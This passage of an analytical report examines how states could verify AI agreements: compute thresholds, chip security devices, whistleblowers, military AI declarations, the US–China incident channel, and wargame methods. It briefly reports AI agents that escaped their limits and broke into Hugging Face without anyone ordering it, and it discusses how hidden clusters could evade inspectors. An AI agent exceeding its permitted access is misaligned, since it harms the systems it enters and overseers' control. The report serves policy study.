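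The two sides could protect a company's secrets during workload checks by jointly guarding a small computing centre. The inspecting state would supply and secure the computers, and the inspected state would control what information leaves the centre, perhaps only a yes or a no. This is an example of what Drexler calls structured transparency. Some chips can also run a test on secret data without showing the data to the tester, which the UK's AI Security Institute has tried in a pilot with Anthropic.

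However, states shouldn't yet rely on chips to guard secrets or report on themselves. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Baker and colleagues cite 55 flaws found in 2024 in similar Intel and AMD security features. Designers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

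### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place a separate device next to the chip to intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the owner's report or an agreed rule. Some versions would also seal the whole server in a tamper-proof case that blocked forbidden work. An owner who hid such a server could not use it to break the agreement, so this might help even with data centres that inspectors never found.

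If the devices worked, states would rely less on each other's inspectors and more on the devices. B might fear that A had built in a way to spy on B's chips or switch them off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides use one simple, public design, watch each other's manufacturing, and take random samples apart. Any power to disable chips could require approval from several parties, so that no state could use it alone to coerce another.

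The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, because devices added to existing data centres would monitor only part of the traffic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, a small fraction of the cost of a single large data centre.

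### Intelligence and whistleblowers

People may reveal a secret project before any device does. OpenAI credited 287 of its employees with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose letting such employees see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person, and report violations anonymously for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow list of topics. Intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies.

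None of this needs new technology, so it could begin first. But nobody knows how well it would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and AI may let such teams become smaller. Intelligence is also hard for other countries to check. The United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a government that accuses its rival of hiding a data centre may not want to reveal how it knows.

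### How many chips would inspectors have to find?

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. States would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) in a registered facility. The 10^24 limit is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

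The time a hidden cluster needs to reach a limit is

days = T / (86,400 · N · r)

where T is the limit in operations, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each performs per second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 in a common number format. At 40 percent utilisation, r is about 4 × 10^14, and 1,000 chips reach 10^24 in 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume a less precise format that runs faster, along with 50 percent utilisation. At that rate the same chips would need only about 12 days.

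The table uses the slower rate. Its last row shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre of each size.

| Training limit | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
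| Ease of finding | Probably difficult | Unclear | Fairly easy | Easy |

If the limit were 10^24 operations, governments might not find some of the clusters capable of breaking it. A limit of 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would be much easier to enforce, because a state would need about 100,000 chips to break it within a month. But it would permit models trained with 100 times as much compute. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit that inspectors can enforce with confidence and one with a wide margin of safety.

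A cheater with more time needs fewer chips. About 320 could finish a banned run in the 90 days between updates of the register, and about 80 could do so in a year. The draft also bans further training of older models beyond 10^23 operations, which 100 chips could reach in 29 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. At the slower rate, 3,000 chips running for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, nine times the draft's main limit. Their report therefore does not show that inspectors could enforce that limit.

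Better algorithms make verification harder every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, if 1,000 chips can train a model in 29 days now, 333 could do it in the same time after one year, 111 after two and 37 after three. In less than four years, 16 chips would be enough, and a cluster that small would not have to be registered. A hundredfold higher limit is equivalent to about four years of this progress.

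To slow the decline, the draft would also ban research into more efficient training. If the ban cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 1,000 chips to 16 would take about ten years. But research is harder to observe than a data centre. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They consider this possible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that a state might do forbidden research at a small secret site and then want to use its large, monitored clusters for the final training. Inspectors who reviewed the methods used on those clusters could notice new ones. Restrictions on research would be a major sacrifice for many governments and scientists.

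### What a chip count misses

A limit on training does little about models that already exist. Anyone can keep using a published model, and a state that steals a model's weights benefits from the training without doing any. Counting that state's chips would show roughly how many copies it could run, but not whether they were writing software or planning cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025 they thought this mattered less because AI did not clearly seem able to do much AI research. AI now does considerably more of it, so their plan would probably need stronger controls on inference than they expected.

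Small specialised models, such as those that recognise ships or steer drones, may need so little compute that no practical limit would cover them. The draft exempts training runs below 10^22 operations, partly to avoid policing hobbyists, and 16 chips can reach that level in a week or two. Lowering the limit enough to include most military models would mean inspecting universities, small companies and eventually people's homes. An agreement based on compute could therefore reduce the danger of losing control of the most capable systems while doing little to stop an arms race in drones.

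Inspectors may also verify full compliance with a rule that is itself inadequate, since a model can stay within a training limit and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem, and note that even an accurate test score would not prove a model safe.

### Do compute thresholds govern the wrong thing?

Gupta and Reddie think these gaps are a fault of the whole approach. Officials worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but those are hard to measure, so they regulate chips and operations, which they can count. They then focus on the count instead of the harm it was supposed to indicate. Developers have a reason to get more out of permitted hardware, as Tencent and DeepSeek did when they trained leading models on chips that complied with American export rules. A harmless model can fall under the rules just because it is very large.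 Gupta and Reddie add that rules about infrastructure give the few firms that own it more influence over what regulators examine.

They would define a weaponised AI system by its intended use or its ability to cause harm, and measure that ability with regularly updated tests. This would be difficult under a treaty between rivals, because inspectors can test only the models they know about, and testing requires the kind of access that states and companies most want to refuse. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on capabilities, but they settled for one on computing operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats training compute as a stand-in for a better rule, such as international approval of a developer's evidence that its model is safe.

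A threshold makes more sense for choosing which projects to inspect than for measuring danger. A training run above the threshold could trigger tests of the finished model, and the results would determine whether the developer could release it. Gupta and Reddie's criticism still applies to a government that assumes everything below the threshold is safe.

The usual reply to doubts about any single method is that none has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the data between them, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Suppose that each has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one catches it is

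1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88 percent

In the earlier illustration of an even contest, better detection on this scale would cut the trust A needs in B from 74 percent to 12 percent, provided inspectors caught the cheating in time. The layers also reinforce each other, because a state that wanted to defeat the sensors would need help from engineers, any of whom might reveal the plan.

But the layers' failures may not be independent. If a small, loyal team would evade whistleblowers, interviews and spies, those three layers together are about as effective as one, and the combined chance of detection falls to 76 percent. The chance could be much lower for a small hidden data centre with older chips, because the three technical layers help only with chips that inspectors know about or that carry special hardware. The argument for adding layers is therefore stronger for large projects than for the 1,000-chip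 case.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification could keep any capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Inspectors who can only find large projects would still be useful for that, though much less so for enforcing a ban that has to hold for decades.

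### Chips and institutions as complements

On the complement view, control of chips makes agreements possible, and those agreements then make it safer to have chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would reward states that accept inspection, because normally only members could buy AI chips from other members. Baker and colleagues see a benefit for exporters too. If the United States could verify how a buyer used its chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules and sell more chips.

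The compute ratio would still matter with institutions in place. Suppose that A has 90,000 registered chips, B has 10,000, and both have kept every promise. If the agreement collapsed, A could perform a training run of 10^26 operations in 32 days, while B would need 289. B would know this when it signed, so it might demand a limit on the number of chips as well as on their use. It might also value having A's chips in known places, since Scher and colleagues note that registered data centres are easier to disable if a state tries to break out of the agreement. Registration would therefore give B some protection, but it would also give both sides a list of targets.

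*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserve the American lead. That lead could protect the United States from a rival's AI, but it would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory or reassure China. Export controls can also make later verification harder. If they push China to build a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors can no longer learn most of what they need from a few foreign suppliers, and China has less reason to accept inspections in return for chips.

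Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing states' or firms' secrets. Those tools take years to build, and in the meantime algorithms improve and more chips spread to unregistered locations. The opportunity to combine computing capacity with governance institutions may therefore be temporary. A government that wants the option of an agreement in 2030 would have to start tracking chips and testing verification tools well before it decided whether to sign one.

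## Limits on coercive use and what states have agreed

Governments have made commitments about AI without waiting for better inspection tools. Since 2023 they have signed declarations on military AI and held talks at the United Nations, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Almost none of these commitments lets one state check whether another is complying. Many also restrain states less than they seem to, because they specify who must make a decision but not what a state may do.

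### Having, using and deciding

A limit on possessing AI restricts what a state may own, for example by capping its chips or banning a type of weapon. A limit on use lets the state keep the system but forbids certain actions. A rule on who decides allows both the system and the action, as long as a person approves the action. How much each achieves depends on the kind of coercion.

| | Limit on having it | Limit on use | Rule on who decides |
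|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber tool that finds software flaws** | Would weaken defence as well as attack | Could protect hospitals or power grids, if victims can identify attackers | Could forbid attacks that no person ordered |
| **Software that recommends targets** | Hard to enforce, since the models can be small | Could rule out some targets | Works only if the person has time to judge |
| **Threat to cut off chips** | Would shrink the lead behind the threat | Would have to separate blackmail from ordinary export controls | No effect, because people already make the threat |

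States A and B both need the cyber tool to repair their own software, so neither is likely to give it up. A ban on attacking hospitals would let them keep it, but B would discover a violation only after the damage was done, and might blame the wrong country. A rule that people must approve every intrusion would not stop an attack that A's government wanted. It is better suited to preventing accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered. The rule would still have needed technical controls to enforce it in that case, since the agents had already escaped the limits on them.

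A rule on who decides may require little, as the targeting software shows. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after a person activates it, and that the person may not know what it will hit, or when. With a targeting aid, an officer still gives the order, but one who has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

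In the third case, A threatens to stop selling chips to B unless B gives way in some dispute. This is probably the most direct way to turn a lead in compute into coercion. It involves no AI system, so a promise of human control doesn't cover it. Washington describes its chip controls as a security measure, but Beijing treats them as pressure and can apply pressure of its own through its mineral exports. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls the same week the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

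### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree that they should follow the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate the systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

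The first version of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy called for human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this passage before other states joined in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is narrower because it covers only the decision. An AI system could still analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles, and the president would then have a few minutes to decide how to respond to a warning that might be wrong.

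The Lima statement isn't binding either, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to confirm compliance. Still, it was the first limit on military AI that the two governments had jointly accepted. It was probably easy for them to accept, since neither wanted to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has sought wider agreement. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. The REAIM documents thus became more detailed but lost the endorsement of the two states that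 matter most, whereas supporters of voluntary declarations often expect them to gain signatures and grow stricter over time.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

UN talks on autonomous weapons could produce a stronger kind of limit. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an expert group had already drafted "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch wanted states to turn into a binding protocol within a year. The Red Cross wants to ban states from having autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict how states use the rest.

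The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Early on 21 November, the conference settled for two more years of work to "elaborate" an instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

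The expert group may still recommend that the instrument be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations, but such votes are not binding. Those states could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997, but a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armed forces it most needs to restrain.

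The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as they do to all weapons. They require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. However, courts and investigators apply these rules mainly after an attack, and the rules do little to reduce the danger that two automated systems will respond to each other before anyone can intervene.

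### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official texts nearly match. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) beside that of China's State Council. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". The American text says the next exchange would take place "by" November and the Chinese text says "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

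More seriously, neither passage forbids any use of AI or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments had still not settled the details two months later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

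The AI dialogue is also part of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both, and they held a first session of the dialogue in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. These topics concern losing control of AI or letting it spread, where American and Chinese interests overlap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments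 separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A working channel would need institutions that don't yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is most valuable when the victim can't tell which has happened, but a state that attacked on purpose could use it to claim an accident.

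In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance it was an accident. Beijing expects Washington to report 90 percent of real accidents as accidents, but also to call 60 percent of deliberate attacks accidents.

| What Beijing receives | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because no channel exists | 70% |
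| A message saying it was an accident | 78% |
| The same message, with records that an attacker could fake only a tenth of the time | 95% |
| Silence, although a channel exists | 37% |

A message without supporting evidence helps only slightly. Records that are hard to fake help much more, but they might expose a company's methods or a security flaw, which is presumably why Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. The last row shows that even a voluntary arrangement can change behaviour. Once Beijing expects a warning, its absence looks suspicious, so Washington has a reason to report accidents it would otherwise prefer to keep quiet. The same expectation makes a badly run channel dangerous, because an honest government that hadn't yet heard about an accident from its own companies would look guilty.

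### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC of an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

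China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. HotNews' *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* and Rediff (2026) quote this line in nearly the same words. Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's version, since it covers all AI, but it does not mention military decisions. It describes what Xi thought the two countries should do, and neither confirms nor contradicts what Bessent said.

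An earlier summit gives reason for caution about Bessent's report. After that summit, in May 2026, the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Bessent's report may be accurate, and "human control" is close enough to his wording that Beijing would have little reason to object. But it is hard to hold Beijing to a promise that only Washington has described.

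Bessent also described the promise in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks out and destroys a truck by itself would break the first version but not the second. Both versions use the word "involved", which is weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, because a general who approves an operation in the morning and lets software choose its targets all day is still involved.

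| Commitment | What it limits | Who accepted it | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Mostly who decides and how states test systems | The US and over 50 others, not China | None | Nobody |
| REAIM documents, 2023–26 | General principles | The US and China in 2023, neither in 2026 | None | Nobody |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Who decides to use nuclear weapons | The US and China | None | Nobody |
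| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Nothing, but it provides information | The US and China | None | Each side reports on itself |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Who decides on military action | The US and China, by the American account | None, and unwritten | Nobody |
| UN work on autonomous weapons | Possibly having and using them | 128 treaty members, to continue until 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |

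### Limits inside the United States

A state's own laws and companies can also limit how it uses AI. In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose models were already running on classified networks, refused to give up contract restrictions that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with surveillance data. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that elected governments and their armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to fight.

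In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

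Both sides had a serious point. It would be strange for a private company to set the rules of war, and its rules could change with its management. But under the Pentagon's position, the only limits would be the law and the department's own policies. Those policies require commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but they don't ban autonomous weapons. According to Frudd, two Senate bills on human responsibility in military AI that Mark Kelly introduced in June had not passed by late November. Hegseth meanwhile announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

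The dispute also affects what other countries can expect, because a company's restrictions offer a rival little protection if the government can switch to another supplier within a day. China's defence ministry could also take the dispute as a sign of how Washington treats limits in general, although the dispute was at least partly about who had the authority to set them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses a different problem, the danger of losing control of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to adopt internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a committee of each company's board responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may reduce the danger, and its outside auditors provide more verification than any of the declarations on military AI. However, it governs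 companies and does not address how the US government may use what they build.

### Will unverified promises hold in a crisis?

A state could remove the human step from a weapon with a software update, which no satellite would see. Whether it would want to depends on what it loses by waiting for a person. Suppose that m is the chance that an automated system would attack by mistake in a crisis when a person would have stopped it, and L is the damage from that mistake. Let r be the chance that waiting for a person lets a real enemy attack succeed, and K the damage from that attack. A state that cares only about its own losses will keep the person if

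m · L > r · K

As an invented example, let m be 1 percent, L be 100 and K be 50, so the expected loss from a mistake is 1. In peacetime r might be 0.5 percent, which makes the expected loss from waiting 0.25, and the state keeps its promise without inspectors. If rising tension pushes r to 5 percent, the expected loss from waiting becomes 2.5 and automation looks safer, so the promise is least reliable when the two sides are closest to war.

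If B suspects that A has automated, B must expect faster attacks. This raises B's own r and gives it a reason to automate too, even if A has kept its word. Liao says that China's armed forces already want AI so that they can act faster than their adversaries.

But r is not high for every weapon. A country with missile submarines can take hours to decide on nuclear retaliation without losing the ability to retaliate, so the Lima statement should be comparatively easy to keep. At the other extreme, a ship may have 30 seconds to shoot down a missile, and no navy is likely to promise that a person will approve each shot. This suggests writing separate rules for different kinds of decisions. A vague promise about all military decisions encourages governments to make exceptions, and each exception makes it less clear what the promise covers.

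Promises can also do some good before anyone can verify them. Officials can cite them when objecting to a commander's proposal to automate a weapon, and negotiators can start from wording already agreed. The idea of human control over nuclear weapons was dropped from the Political Declaration but returned in Seoul and Lima within about a year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. The benefit to mutual security is modest, and nobody has yet seen whether any of these promises affects what governments do in a crisis.

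### Why would a leading state accept limits?

Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He told CNBC that the United States is ahead in AI and must stay ahead, and he saw no conflict between that and keeping people involved. He is right about the weak version of the promise, which barely changes American relative security. A stronger version would be a real sacrifice for the side with more compute.

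Suppose state A's AI can identify 90,000 targets a day and state B's can identify 10,000, and each state has 100 officers to review them in ten-hour shifts. If an officer can approve a list of hundreds at once, A keeps its nine-to-one advantage. If each target takes two minutes to review, the officers can approve at most 30,000 a day, and A's advantage drops to three to one. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, each side can approve only 3,000, and they are equal. Requiring meaningful human control would make the number of trained officers matter more than computing capacity, and A may have no more officers than B. A leading state therefore has a reason to prefer the word "involved", while a weaker one has a reason to ask for a stricter requirement.

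The two governments' positions partly fit this pattern. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, and Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The American delegation in Geneva was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Trump, by Bessent's account, agreed with Xi on human involvement. A realist like Mearsheimer would expect this from a state that is ahead. But China's weaker position doesn't fully explain its policy, since China too declined to endorse the REAIM documents in 2024 and 2026.

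A still has some reasons to accept stronger limits despite its lead. More compute means more automated systems that could start a war by mistake, and a limit that B trusts would make an early attack less likely. A's lead in models may also be brief, so A might do better by agreeing on rules while it has the most influence over them than by asking for protection after B catches up.

These reasons are weakest for economic threats. Cutting off chips carries little risk of accidental war, and the threat works only while A has chips that B needs, so A has a reason to use it soon. None of the commitments made between 2023 and 2026 restricts such threats. Trump and Bessent both defend the American lead. In the 20 November interview in which he announced the agreement on human involvement, Bessent also promised that "proper chip restrictions" would be in place.

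## How the question can be tested

If the United States and China avoid a serious AI crisis over the next two years, the compute camp could credit the chip restrictions that Bessent promised, and the governance camp could credit the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement. Both policies would have been in place at the same time, so the outcome alone could not show which camp was right.

### What a fair test needs

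A fair test would judge both views by the same outcome. If one camp counts contests won, which measures relative security, and the other counts wars avoided, which measures mutual security, the same events can support both views. Researchers could record both outcomes, as long as they compared the effects of compute and institutions on each.

Compute and institutions would also have to vary separately. Researchers would need cases with and without good inspections, both among rivals with unequal compute and among those with roughly equal compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which a state that is far ahead is also heavily inspected. In it, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war because it fears a superintelligent adversary. To avoid war,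 the United States lets China check that American AI development is moving slowly. China has little compute, so most of the monitoring takes place in the United States.

Finally, a test needs a comparison case to show what would have happened without the computing lead or the agreement. If a state signs a treaty and stays at peace, the treaty helped only if the state would otherwise have been more likely to fight.

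### Why history rarely provides one

Powerful states usually write the rules, so strength and institutions tend to change together. For example, it is hard to say how much of the calm after the 1922 naval treaty came from its limits and how much from American strength.

States also tend to sign agreements when agreeing is easy. Suppose there are 100 rivalries, half of them mild and half bitter. Mild rivalries lead to war 10 percent of the time and bitter ones 40 percent, with or without a treaty. If 40 of the mild pairs sign a treaty but only 10 of the bitter pairs do, 16 percent of the pairs with a treaty go to war, compared with 34 percent of those without. The treaties appear to halve the risk even though they have no effect. Conversely, if states arrange inspections only when they deeply distrust each other, useful inspections may appear to cause wars.

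Researchers can adjust for some of this, as Fuhrmann and Lupu did for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, but the adjustment requires many cases. Only a handful of agreements have limited a major weapon and included on-site inspections.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that no great power has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis with another in 80 years, but that this record may reflect survivorship bias, since people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. The record is also too short to be very reassuring. Even if 20 crises as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had all ended peacefully, that would still be barely consistent with a 14 percent chance of nuclear war in each. With so few events, statistics can't show how much deterrence, treaties and luck each contributed to the outcome.

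### What the other methods can show

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical statistics | Whether strong states or treaty members do better across many cases | States choose their treaties, so the cause is unclear |
| Natural experiments | The effect of a change that came from outside the rivalry | There are few, and each is a single case |
| Formal models | What follows from stated assumptions | The assumptions may be false |
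| Exercises with people | How experienced people reason under pressure | There are too few games to measure how often anything happens |
| Simulations with language models | How one change affects many otherwise identical games | Governments may behave differently |

Export controls are a flawed natural experiment on compute. The pandemic nearly provided a natural experiment on inspections in 2020, when it halted those under New START but left the treaty's limits in force. If inspections had been keeping the United States and Russia calm, relations should have worsened as each side's information went out of date. Relations did collapse, but Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have hidden any effect of the missed inspections.

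A formal model can vary compute and oversight separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Either country could secretly resume development, so monitoring has to make that unattractive. The agreement can last as long as the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains by cooperating.

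Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The follower would need 12 months at the start but only 5.74 months two years later. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when that time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Even 31.8 months is little more than half of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

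In the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A large compute gap makes an agreement easier to keep because the leader has longer to respond to cheating. The payoff table adapted from Drexler gave the opposite result, because a state that expects to win has less reason to cooperate. Both effects could be real. Gan holds fixed what each country gains from cooperating, so the model can't show whether a larger lead would make the leader walk away. It also counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets.

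Some models assume the answer. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map how chips, electricity, water and skilled workers limit a country's AI, and assume that the country's total computing power determines its power in AI. Their map may help a government find bottlenecks, but no result from it could count against the compute view. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, works out the players' most likely actions in several versions of the AGI race, which depend on the payoffs set in each version.

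### Exercises with people

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as states such as the United States and China or as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who reviewed 43 games played over four years reported that races were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile. The players decided how fast to race and what to sign, so the games can't separate the effect of an agreement from the circumstances that led to it.

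RAND runs two-hour exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the players through a crisis. Girven wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 of these exercises, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which is about 13 players per game. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

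*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four games in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. Four games can bring out options and disagreements but are too few to estimate how often officials would choose each option. RAND says its aim is preparedness, and the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) ended with proposals such as better early warning of biological threats and playbooks for using those warnings.

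Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran something closer to an experiment in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US president in a simulated confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew. Later in the game, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team learned either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to keep the status quo.

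Only China's attitude had a significant effect on what the teams did. Better technology or better training may still matter in a crisis, because the experiment could easily have missed their effects. If the teams split evenly, each comparison had only 24 on each side, and a real fall from 60 to 40 percent in the share of teams choosing an action would go undetected about 70 percent of the time. The experiment also did not measure whether the teams' recommendations made anyone safer.

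### Language models as players

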